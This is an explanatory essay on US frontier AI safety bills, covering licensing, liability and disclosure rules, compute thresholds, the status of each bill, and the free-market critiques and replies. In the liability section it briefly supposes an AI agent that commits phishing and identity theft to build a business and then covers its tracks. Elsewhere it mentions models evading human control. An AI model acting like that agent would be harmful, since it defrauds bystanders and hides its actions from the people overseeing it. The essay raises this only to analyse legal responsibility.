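# Free-market critiques of frontier AI safety bills, and whether the claims about licensing, liability and cost are accurate

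## The bills and the legal terms in dispute

Frontier AI safety bills would regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. Supporters want to lower the chance that such a model helps someone make a biological weapon, carries out a major cyberattack or escapes its developer's control. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted such a law since September 2025. Congress has enacted none. Free-market writers, technology investors and trade groups have opposed many of the bills as costly and bad for innovation, and some call them authoritarian. The legislators who wrote the bills reply that the critics misdescribe them. Much of the dispute depends on a few legal terms and on which version of which bill a speaker has in mind.

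### Drafts without a sponsor

Some of the texts in dispute are model legislation, meaning complete draft bills that an outside group writes for legislators to adopt in whole or in part. The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2024 and a revision, the Responsible AI Act, in April 2025. No member of Congress sponsored either. *Model Legislation* (2025), the group's web page offering the revision to congressional offices, describes it as ambitious compared with anything Congress was then discussing, and as something like the minimum that would give humanity a reasonable shot at survival.

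A draft like that can matter without a sponsor because legislative offices can take pieces of it. The center offered to help with compromise bills or with a small portion of the draft, and it did not insist on having its name on the result. Its influence is therefore hard to trace, and a similar clause in a later bill does not prove that the center wrote it. A model bill also gives opponents a full text to attack, without the compromises that a legislature would force on it. Their criticism of that text may be accurate without applying to the law in California.

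In autumn 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, confirmed that it was circulating its own draft bill among lawmakers. The draft would let only a federal judge suspend a model, and only for an imminent catastrophic threat, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

### Licensing, liability and disclosure

A developer about to train a very large model has different legal duties depending on which regulatory tool the legislature has chosen.

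Licensing requires government permission before an activity begins; some bills call this permission a permit. Under a licensing law, the developer applies to an agency before training starts, shows how it will keep the model safe, and waits for an answer. It may need another permit before release. After an accident, the agency can suspend or withdraw its permission, whether or not anybody sues. OpenAI, itself an AI developer, openly advocated licensing for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank. The Center for AI Policy's draft is the main American example of a licensing bill.

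Liability is legal responsibility to pay for harm, or to face penalties, after the fact. Under a pure liability law, our developer could train and release the model whenever it liked, without filing an application or a report. If the model then helped a criminal shut down a hospital network, the hospital or the state could sue the developer. Before any accident, the law influences the developer only through fear of such a lawsuit, which gives it a reason to test the model and perhaps to buy insurance.

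A disclosure law makes developers publish safety plans and report incidents, but lets them decide whether to build or release a model. The law firm Crowell & Moring describes one such law, Illinois's SB 315, in its client alert *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). From 2028 a large developer must keep a public safety framework, a written plan for finding and reducing catastrophic risks from its models. It must publish a report on a model before releasing it. After a serious incident it has 72 hours to tell the state, or 24 if people face an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek penalties if the developer skips any of this, but no official has to approve the model. SB 315 also requires a yearly audit by an outside body.

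*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein 2026), a primer for the Institute for Law & AI, lists the choice between preventing harms and responding to them as one of seven factors in designing an AI law. Licensing is a way to prevent harms, liability is a way to respond to them, and disclosure does a little of each.

Bills combine different regulatory tools, and labels can mislead. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would license the outside bodies that check developers, not AI models. It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90, and the Secretary would have to justify the order at a hearing. A critic can fairly call this emergency power a large one, but it is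 not a permit requirement, because developers could carry on without government approval unless the Secretary intervened.

A 2025 Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal comes much closer to licensing. Developers above a computing threshold would have to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

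### Terms from the courtroom

Liability bills differ widely in how easily a developer can lose a lawsuit. Under reasonable care, the negligence standard, a developer is liable only if it took less care than a reasonable developer would have. The phrase is ordinary legal language, and Curl and Rozenshtein note that Colorado's 2024 AI law on discrimination also uses it. Under strict liability, a developer is liable for the harm its model caused no matter how careful the developer was, much as a demolition firm is liable for damage from its explosives.

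Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the full damages from any one of the parties responsible for an injury. Whoever pays must then seek reimbursement from the others for their shares. A rich developer could therefore end up paying a bankrupt customer's share of the damages.

A private right of action lets people sue under a statute themselves instead of waiting for the attorney general. According to Crowell & Moring, the laws in California, New York and Illinois do not give people that right for violations of their safety duties, with an exception for whistleblower protections.

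Perjury is the crime of knowingly making a false statement under oath or in a document signed under penalty of perjury, so a sincere mistake does not count. This distinction matters in the dispute over whether California's SB 1047 threatened engineers with prison.

### Who the bills cover

These duties apply only to developers that meet the bill's definitions, which rest mostly on numerical thresholds. The usual threshold is a total number of FLOP, the arithmetic operations that computers perform while training a model. All three state laws set it at 10^26, a one followed by 26 zeros. FLOPS, with an S, measures speed in operations per second, and even CSIS confuses the two when explaining the thresholds.

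The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, a tenth of 10^26, and so covers more models. In July 2026 Crowell & Moring wrote that only a handful of models exceeded 10^26, and cited projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. These projections are rough, but because the count may rise, a claim that a bill covers "only a handful of models" should include a date.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts later fine-tuning towards a model's total training operations. A developer that used 9 × 10^25 operations in the original training run and 2 × 10^25 on later fine-tuning would exceed the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

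Most bills then sort the covered developers by size. California and Illinois reserve their heavier duties for developers that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. In Illinois, a company with a model above the compute threshold and $200 million in revenue would have to publish a report on each new model and report serious incidents, but it would not need a safety framework or an audit.

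The FRONTIER Act also uses spending to define the developers it covers. A "large" developer is one that, over 36 months, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a "very large" developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. Because a developer must meet both tests, a laboratory that had spent $3 billion and sold almost nothing would be exempt from the framework and audit duties, however capable its model. The bill would let an official in the Commerce Department raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if better methods made dangerous models cheaper to train, only Congress could bring those models back under the law.

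### Where the bills stand

The table gives the position on December 2, 2026.

| Bill | Threshold | Main tool | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy draft (April 2024, revised April 2025) | In the 2024 version, tiers of concern that rest partly on training compute | Licensing, through permits | Model legislation; no sponsor |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26 FLOP and over $100 million in training cost | Liability, with mandatory safety plans | Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 |
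| California SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Disclosure | Law; Newsom signed it in September 2025 |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP, plus a test of the developer's size | Disclosure | Law; Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Disclosure, with yearly third-party audits | Law; Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026; audits start in 2028 |
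| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | 10^26 FLOP; higher tiers by revenue and AI spending | Disclosure and audits, with emergency orders | Before House committees; one of its two lead authors is rewriting it |
| SAFE AI Act | Frontier models | Disclosure, with civil penalties and emergency powers | Outline only, from November 19, 2026 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Capability: systems that match or exceed human cognition across many tasks | Prohibition, and a pause on advanced development | Proposal of September 2026; not enacted |

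The bills that have become law are all disclosure laws. CSIS found the same pattern in its wider comparison, where the strictest state proposals failed and the ones that passed resemble what leading developers already do. Critics of "AI safety bills" in general may therefore be objecting mainly to bills that have not become law. This does not address concerns about future laws, since several federal proposals go further than the states have.

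The FRONTIER Act grew out of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on June 4, 2026. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Trahan has since changed her position on preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. The July text would bar states from adding their own duties on the subjects it covers. Her plan, released on November 19, would let stricter state laws stand, according to *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026), though she had not published the full text by November 29. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) summarizes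 a Politico report that Obernolte has not signed on to the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him.

Two newer proposals take different approaches. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer describe their SAFE AI Act as a minimum standard that states may build on. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligent systems. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their bill would also halt advanced development until a new agency has rules for reviewing models, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violators. Among the 2026 proposals, this pause followed by model review comes closest to licensing.

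Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so any of these that has not passed by early January 2027 must start again in a Congress where Democrats will hold majorities in both chambers. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reported on the views of three speakers at a Washington panel on December 1. A Utah legislator was not confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive AI law within twelve months, and the head of a privacy group did not expect one. The technology industry's representative expected some movement but questioned how comprehensive it would be.

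### The people arguing

Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who was once chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, has written against the bills, as has Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute. Both think tanks favour light regulation and depend on donations. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm known as a16z, has a more direct interest because it owns shares in AI companies, and rules that raise those companies' costs could lower the value of its holdings. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) represents its member technology companies in Washington. Its president, Matt Schruers, wants one national standard.

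On the other side, Jason Green-Lowe led the Center for AI Policy and defended its draft. Scott Wiener, a California state senator, wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has argued in scholarly work for holding developers strictly liable. Brad Carson, a former congressman, heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that objected that the draft Great American AI Act was too weak. Advocacy groups also depend on donations, often from people who already share their view of the risks.

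The developers do not belong clearly to either camp. OpenAI endorsed SB 315. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an outline for federal legislation on November 30, 2026, and that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public that month. The outline included government power to block unsafe models. Both companies would have to obey the laws they are helping to shape. Both also have safety frameworks already, so their support is weak evidence that the same duties would be inexpensive for a developer starting from nothing.

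## The free-market case against frontier AI safety bills

Free-market critics of these bills think people should by default be free to build and sell a new technology without asking the government first, a principle Adam Thierer calls permissionless innovation. The R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes his rule as letting experiments go ahead unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat, and using targeted laws to deal with specific abuses. Under this approach, anyone who wants a new rule has to show the danger first. Supporters of the bills think this puts the burden of proof on the wrong side when the danger is an irreversible disaster.

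Some of the critics' arguments are about rights and blame, and would still apply even if a safety law cost developers nothing. The rest are predictions about what regulators, companies and insurers would do, and evidence could refute them. Critics tend to make both kinds of argument in the same article, so readers can mistakenly think that disproving a cost estimate refutes the whole case.

### Punishing misuse instead of regulating the tool

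In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025), Matt Perault, head of AI policy at a16z, argues that an AI model is a general tool and that the person who misuses it should be held responsible. Laws on fraud, civil rights and consumer protection already apply to people who break them with AI. He concludes that governments should give prosecutors the training and money to enforce those laws, and should leave model development alone. Lawmakers took much the same approach to the internet, putting no duties on TCP/IP, the protocol that connects computers, and holding websites and users responsible for what they did over it. Perault adds that if someone attacks a neighbour with a hammer, the law punishes the attacker and does not regulate how hammers are made.

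Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who campaigned against SB 1047, uses the example of an electric motor, which can drive a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability* quotes his argument that motor makers who had to pay for every harmful use would shut down or make motors too small to be useful.

These examples rest on the belief that it is fair for people to answer for what they do, and unfair for a toolmaker to answer for a stranger's crime. Cost estimates cannot prove or disprove that belief. *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, from a16z, proposes a rebuttable presumption based on it. A court would assume that the user was responsible for an unlawful output unless evidence showed that the developer was clearly at fault, for example because it had designed the product for wrongdoing.

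The first reply is that the critics' comparison of AI to a tool depends on which tool they choose. American law does not license hammer makers, but it does license explosives manufacturers, and the Federal Aviation Administration certifies an airliner's design before it carries passengers. Prosecution deters a fraudster who hopes to enjoy the money, but it does little to deter an attacker who expects to die, and if a model does damage that no user intended, there may be no guilty user to prosecute. On biological and chemical weapons, *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, answers that the real danger lies in access to precursor materials, which governments can control without regulating AI. Those controls would not stop cyberattacks, which need no rare materials.

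Economists generally want liability to fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply. The a16z guide also concedes part of the opposing case, that platforms control the design of their systems and users cannot rewrite a model. It objects that developers facing such liability would refuse whole categories of useful requests.

The firm also suggests changing existing law. It asks legislators to consider caps on damages and a statute of repose, which is a deadline for lawsuits that runs from a product's release. It also wants courts to make each defendant pay only its own share of the damages. These changes may be sensible, but they would leave developers less exposed to liability than ordinary law does in many states, and the claim that existing law is adequate does not support them.

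### A permit as a prior restraint on speech

The other argument of principle is constitutional. A prior restraint is a government order or permit requirement that stops speech before it reaches an audience, whereas an ordinary penalty is imposed afterwards. American courts presume that prior restraints violate the First Amendment. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court struck down a law that let judges shut down "malicious" newspapers, and in 1971 it refused to stop the press from publishing the Pentagon Papers. Permit systems worry courts because an official can suppress a work by delaying a decision on the application. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) the Court said that a film censor must decide quickly, carry the burden of proof and submit to prompt review by a judge.

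Applied to AI, the argument is that software and its output are forms of expression and a licence to train or release a model is a permit to publish, so a licensing law would be presumptively unconstitutional. Different critics make different parts of this argument. In a 2024 Reason article, *The Authoritarian Side of Effective Altruism Comes for AI*, Neil Chilson objected that the Center for AI Policy's draft would make companies get permits before developing software. The a16z guide calls AI outputs "likely protected". Brian Chau, Dean Ball and Van Lindberg drafted a federal bill in 2024 to block state laws like SB 1047, and Chau's newsletter, From the New World, presents it as a defence of "research and publishing freedoms".

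Courts have only partly accepted this argument. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that export licensing of encryption source code was a prior restraint, but the court withdrew that opinion when it agreed to rehear the case, so it is not binding. A different appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. A government lawyer defending an AI permit would argue that the permit likewise targets what a model does.

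Model weights, the numbers that training produces, are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because nobody reads them to learn an idea. In May 2025, at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. Reason, a libertarian magazine with an incentive to claim stronger protections, called the free speech protections of AI companies legally ambiguous in its October 2025 article *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI*.

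People who worry about catastrophic risk also take the objection seriously. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark and Scher (2025) find that the Constitution significantly constrains licensing and the classification of AI research, although they expect the First Amendment to protect algorithms and outputs only to some degree. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to shut down frontier AI development.

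The argument is strongest against a licence to publish an open-weight model, because the developer is distributing a work for others to study. It does not apply to the laws in California, New York and Illinois, which require no permit. A critic would have to challenge those laws under the separate doctrine of compelled speech. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* warns that a disclosure mandate may be unconstitutional if the information is controversial or unduly burdensome to provide.

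### What a regulator can know in advance

The remaining arguments are predictions, including that regulators cannot tell beforehand which safeguards will work on systems that surprise even their developers. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made this case against a 291-page draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, which would place a general "duty of care" on AI developers. The same input to a model can produce different outputs, and some harms appear only after a wide release, so developers test what they can before release and correct the rest afterwards. Cato's example is an OpenAI model that agreed with users too readily. The company responded after users noticed. Cato argues that under a vague duty, developers would repeatedly delay releases and do less of the research that makes models reliable.

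a16z's *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, a podcast episode, adds that rules on development are hard to define and soon obsolete. Its speakers would wait until researchers better understand marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what people can already do without it. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, comes to a similar difficulty from a less settled position. He is cautious about new regulation, but he finds it practical in principle to make developers evaluate an internal model before using it to build the next one. He then asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that the model was safe enough.

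The most direct reply is Salib (2025), *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*. Peter Salib, a law professor who describes himself as generally sceptical of AI regulation, points out that neither SB 1047 nor the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed required any particular safeguard. Developers had to write a plan and act reasonably, but could choose their methods. A flexible standard suits a field where nobody yet knows the best precautions. He also objects that complaints about vague wording and overstretched regulators would count against any law.

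Salib has the stronger argument where a bill lets the developer choose the safeguards. Critics have objected both to specified safeguards, which they say assume knowledge that regulators lack, and to general standards, as when Chilson complained that SB 1047 used variations of "reasonable" more than 30 times. Both complaints can be fair, but anyone who makes both should say what wording would be acceptable. Cato's example is also limited, because OpenAI could learn from releasing a flattering chatbot only because the mistake was easy to undo. The harm from releasing a model that helps people build pathogens could be much harder to undo.

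The argument is strong against licensing, because an agency that approves or rejects a training run must judge whether the applicant's safeguards will work, even if the applicant chose them.

### Capture by incumbents or by activists

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the people with the most at stake in its decisions. Critics make two versions of this charge.

In the first, large developers benefit because they can afford lawyers and auditors, so they tolerate or even help to write rules that smaller rivals cannot meet. In testimony to a House subcommittee, Chilson (2025) called overregulation the biggest threat to competition in AI. Thierer, in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*, borrows a line from the former White House technology official Jennifer Pahlka: "paperwork favors the powerful." Incumbents do take part in the drafting. According to Khan (2026),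 in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, 2026, the same week that its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. This shows influence, but whether safety laws concentrate the market is a separate empirical question.

Chilson's 2024 article makes the second version of the argument, in which a faction takes control of the agency. Chilson expected effective altruists to staff California's proposed regulator and block research they disliked. Their movement tries to do the most good per dollar, and some of its members prioritize preventing human extinction. Chilson added that the Center for AI Policy's proposed agency would be funded by its own fines and fees, which gives it a reason to levy them. Green-Lowe (2024), in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, called the article deeply misleading about what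 the draft covered.

The two versions predict opposite behaviour, since an agency that OpenAI controlled would keep approving OpenAI's models and one run by activists would not. AI companies and activists can still be allies for a while. The economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after the preachers who campaigned for bans on Sunday liquor sales and the illegal sellers who profited from them. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, worries about political pressure on a licensing body from both the industry and anti-AI groups.

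Politicians may also use the power for their own ends. In *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*, Ball told Mounk that the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic's Claude a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. In the endnotes to his testimony to another House hearing in June, Chilson (2026) cites his article with Thierer, "What's Worse Than an 'FDA for AI?' Whatever Just Happened to Anthropic".

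The Pentagon episode supports the critics' distrust of officials, but those officials did not need an AI safety law to act. Defeating a bill would not reduce the government's procurement powers, and a statute with deadlines and judicial review might restrain officials more than the present arrangement. Regulatory capture is also easier where an agency can decide who enters the market. Under the existing state laws, an attorney general who can seek penalties over a missing safety plan can do much less for an incumbent or a faction.

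### The victims of delay

If a safety review delays a model for six months, people who would have benefited from it during that time lose out, but nobody can identify them. Regulators face hearings and headlines if they approve a dangerous product but usually not if they delay a useful one, so critics expect them to delay too much. Economists developed this argument about new medicines, and critics apply it to AI. A Lawfare article warns that the public would miss "new tools, cures, and fixes", and that losses accumulate because each innovation builds on earlier ones. Thierer also warns about falling behind China in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future*.

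Lyons (2025) argues in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* that laws on high-risk decisions such as hiring and lending discourage the use of AI where it might reduce discrimination, because the alternative to a flawed algorithm is often a biased manager, who is harder to test or correct.

The argument holds only if delaying a model causes more deaths than the safety review prevents. Suppose a new model would help doctors prevent 1,000 deaths a year, so that a six-month review would lead to 500 deaths. If the review lowers the chance of a disaster that would kill a million people by more than one in 2,000, it prevents more deaths on average than it causes. If it lowers the chance by only one in 10,000, it prevents 100 deaths on average, and the critics are right. Nobody knows the true figures, and delay does much less harm if doctors can already use a similar model.

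The argument is sound as far as it goes, but it counts only the harm from delay, not the harm the rules might prevent. It also applies only to rules that cause delay, and a developer can publish a safety plan while training continues. Supporters of the bills can add that a serious accident would also cause delays, and a16z partly agrees. Its liability guide warns that a market built on unsafe practices could collapse under public backlash.

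### Liability that could bankrupt developers

Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, is usually cited for the claim that full liability would drive useful AI services out of business. In *Who should be held liable for AI's harms?* (2023), he gives the example of a bank robbery planned by email. Nobody would sue the email provider, which had no control over the crime. A zoo that leaves the lion's cage unlocked is different because it could easily have prevented the harm. Cowen thinks a language model is usually more like the email provider, or like a book or map that a terrorist consults. A model can produce almost limitless kinds of content, so holding providers fully liable for every consequence "would probably bankrupt them".

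Cowen attributes the least-cost-avoider rule to the Coase theorem, but the legal scholar Guido Calabresi developed it. Strictly, the Coase theorem holds that if bargaining cost nothing, the parties would reach an efficient result whoever was liable. This error does not weaken Cowen's argument, which depends on who can prevent the harm cheaply.

He does not claim that AI liability would be uninsurable. Other sources offer mixed evidence on that question. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have sought government permission to limit their cover for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* explains that insurers regard the risks as too broad and obscure to price. EconoFact reports the same retreat but finds other insurers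 developing policies specifically for AI. Much of this evidence concerns businesses that use AI, and it is of little help in judging whether a frontier developer could insure against a catastrophe.

Geistfeld (2026) makes a better argument, based on insurance, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*. Strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect if it raises their cost of insuring against injury by more than the extra safety is worth. This is a reason to compare liability rules, not to exempt developers from liability altogether.

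The main reply to Cowen is that liability of the SB 1047 type concerns disasters, which are far narrower than "all their different kinds of output". A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says excessive litigation is least worrying where the trigger for liability is clear and rare, as with extreme risks. For harms too large for any company to pay for, another LawAI commentary proposes punitive damages in "near-miss" cases, where a small accident could easily have become a catastrophe. To spread the risk, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) suggests catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a defined disaster happens, and Trout (2024) points to terrorism and nuclear power, where government already backs private insurers or operators.

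Cowen's prediction is plausible under unlimited liability for everything a chatbot writes. He also accepts that partial liability might make sense if a simple fix would stop a model from producing some harmful information. In *AI and economic liability* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he denied that zero corporate liability is always correct.

### Where the critics disagree, and who has moved

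Critics who favor regulating uses of AI disagree about whether any uses need special rules. Lyons rejects Colorado's AI law, even though it regulates uses, arguing that general discrimination law should cover a biased algorithm and a biased supervisor alike. By contrast, a16z would consider special liability rules for medicine, mental health and children.

Critics also disagree about the role of courts. Perault relies on judges to apply existing law to new tools. In a comment thread on Hyperdimensional, Ball's newsletter, a commenter who is apparently Ball says society should not entrust such technical questions to "random judges and juries". Robin Hanson, Cowen's colleague at George Mason, has by contrast suggested liability rules for AI that rapidly becomes powerful. The essay *Foom Liability* takes up his idea and proposes requiring the most ambitious laboratories to insure against $10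 billion to $100 billion of damage.

Andreessen Horowitz has changed its public position more than the think tanks have. In June 2023 its co-founder Marc Andreessen published a manifesto attacking arguments for guardrails, as Fortune (2023) reported. In January 2025 Perault opposed regulating model development. The firm's later *Roadmap* accepts a limited national transparency standard. Developers would disclose only basic facts such as a model's release date, languages and intended uses, and would not have to publish a safety framework or report incidents. The *Roadmap* also suggests that a federal office test models for national-security dangers, including help with biological attacks and the ability to evade human control.

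Ball's position has changed mostly in emphasis. In 2025 he called the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". By April 2026 Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability, and Ball, who still rejected licensing, wrote that laissez-faire was unlikely to work either. His support for some regulation predates Mythos, since in 2025 Salib had already counted him among the writers who accept that AI could cause large disasters and want targeted rules.

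Thierer asked Congress in May 2025 for a "learning period", a pause in new state AI rules. That September, he urged Congress to act promptly on a national framework (Thierer, 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"*). The R Street Institute's list of his recommendations begins with overriding state rules on frontier laboratories and models, so he wants Congress to act mainly to stop states from making such rules.

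Since the November 2026 election, Cato and AEI writers have discussed what legislation might look like, though neither group has embraced the existing bills. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees room for a light-touch law that addresses "core concerns" and could survive a presidential veto. Howell (2026), in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?*, writes for AEI that managing risk in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing it in frontier models. Unlike the hammer analogy, this view keeps frontier models in the regulatory debate.

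## The case for licensing and liability

An externality is harm to people outside a transaction, such as factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing. Economists, including most free-market ones, expect companies to do too much of anything that harms others if they don't have to pay for the harm. Supporters of licensing and liability say this applies to frontier AI. The developer collects the revenue from its model, but if the model helps a terrorist make a bioweapon, strangers suffer nearly all of the harm.

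Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, thinks the textbook remedy, a tax, suits carbon dioxide better than AI. Economists can estimate the damage from one more ton of carbon dioxide, though nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. Nobody can say how much risk an AI training run adds, but investigators can often trace the harm from an accident to one company's model. Weil would therefore make developers pay after the harm occurs, through tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation.

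The argument in *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) is mainly about bystanders. Weil accepts that customers who dislike a product can take their money elsewhere, but someone who loses her savings to another person's AI agent was never a customer and doesn't have that option.

AI also produces benefits that developers cannot charge for, and a critic could say that these offset the harms developers don't pay for. Weil answers that governments can reward the benefits directly, with grants, tax credits and prizes. Excusing developers from paying for accidents is a poorly targeted subsidy, because it is worth most to the companies with the most dangerous models. This argument is right in principle, but it relies on Congress to fund the right things.

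Jason Green-Lowe proposed a different remedy for the same problem. In the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he said that private AI companies lack the right incentives to deal fully with the risk, so the federal government must monitor them and be ready to step in. Announcing the revised draft, the Center for AI Policy (2025) proposed that independent auditors check a developer's safeguards and that a new federal office review the audits before issuing a deployment permit. Green-Lowe called this a second pair of eyes and thought it unreasonable to bet the world's future on every developer always behaving responsibly.

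Scott Wiener bases his argument more on how Congress has behaved. In Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026), he complained that Washington was declining to regulate AI while telling the states not to regulate it either. His vetoed bill, SB 1047, relied partly on liability. He now presents SB 53, a disclosure law, as a good national standard.

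### Why a negligence suit may fail

A plaintiff who sues a developer for negligence must prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the injury, and that the injury was foreseeable. Weil expects plaintiffs to have difficulty proving each of these.

Courts usually ask narrow questions about care. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives the example of an SUV that hits a pedestrian. The court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether he needed such a heavy car or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Similarly, a court would probably ask whether an AI developer ran the standard tests, not whether it should have trained the model at all. A developer that followed industry practice could win even if its engineers knew the practice was inadequate.

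To prove causation, the plaintiff must name a precaution the developer could have taken and show that it would have prevented the injury. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil's summary of his own law review article, adds that under current law "don't build it" does not count as a reasonable precaution. If nobody has yet invented a safeguard that works, the plaintiff has no precaution to name. The developer also holds most of the evidence.

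To illustrate the problem of foreseeability, Weil imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks. The user had no way of knowing, and the developer may not have foreseen this particular scheme, so the victims may have nobody they can successfully sue.

Other lawyers think negligence law can cope better than this. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Anat Lior of Drexel University says a court can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances. If a driverless car runs a red light, nobody needs to inspect its software to conclude something was wrong. Ryan Calo of the University of Washington says in the same article that negligence suits can push AI companies towards better testing, as they have in computer security. In the Yale Journal on Regulation,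 Ramakrishnan offers a "qualified defense" of negligence as a rule for developers of general-purpose models.

Product liability may also help some victims. In the Character Technologies case, the court treated the chatbot's language model as a product. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* says this makes strict product liability claims possible. Weil's 2024 claim that negligence was the only clearly available route therefore looks a little dated. But product liability generally applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, so it may not cover harm a model causes before anyone has bought it.

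### Liability without fault

Weil wants courts or legislatures to treat frontier AI development as an "abnormally dangerous activity" and hold developers strictly liable, as they do people who use explosives or keep tigers. Weil (2024), in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, quotes the test from the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American law that judges often follow. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must be uncommon.

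Training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP is clearly uncommon. The other condition is harder for Weil to establish, because a judge must first accept that the danger is real, and because the test refers to physical harm. A judge could apply the test to a model that helps someone build a pathogen but not to one that steals data. Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful.

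Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide what a careful developer would have done. Developers would also have a reason to look for new safeguards, since following standard practice would no longer protect them. Weil says strict liability would discourage only AI that does more harm than good, because a developer whose model does more good could pay for the harm and still profit. That holds only if the developer can charge for most of the benefit. If its model leads to a cheap cure that anyone can copy, the developer may earn little from the cure and still owe the full cost of an accident.

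The bills that Weil supports are narrower than his theory. He helped design Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, under which a plaintiff would have to show that the AI did something that would be a tort if a person did it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it. The original developer would then pay, however careful it had been. Some torts depend on a state of mind, so judges and juries would have to presume about the AI whatever they would infer about a person who behaved the same way.

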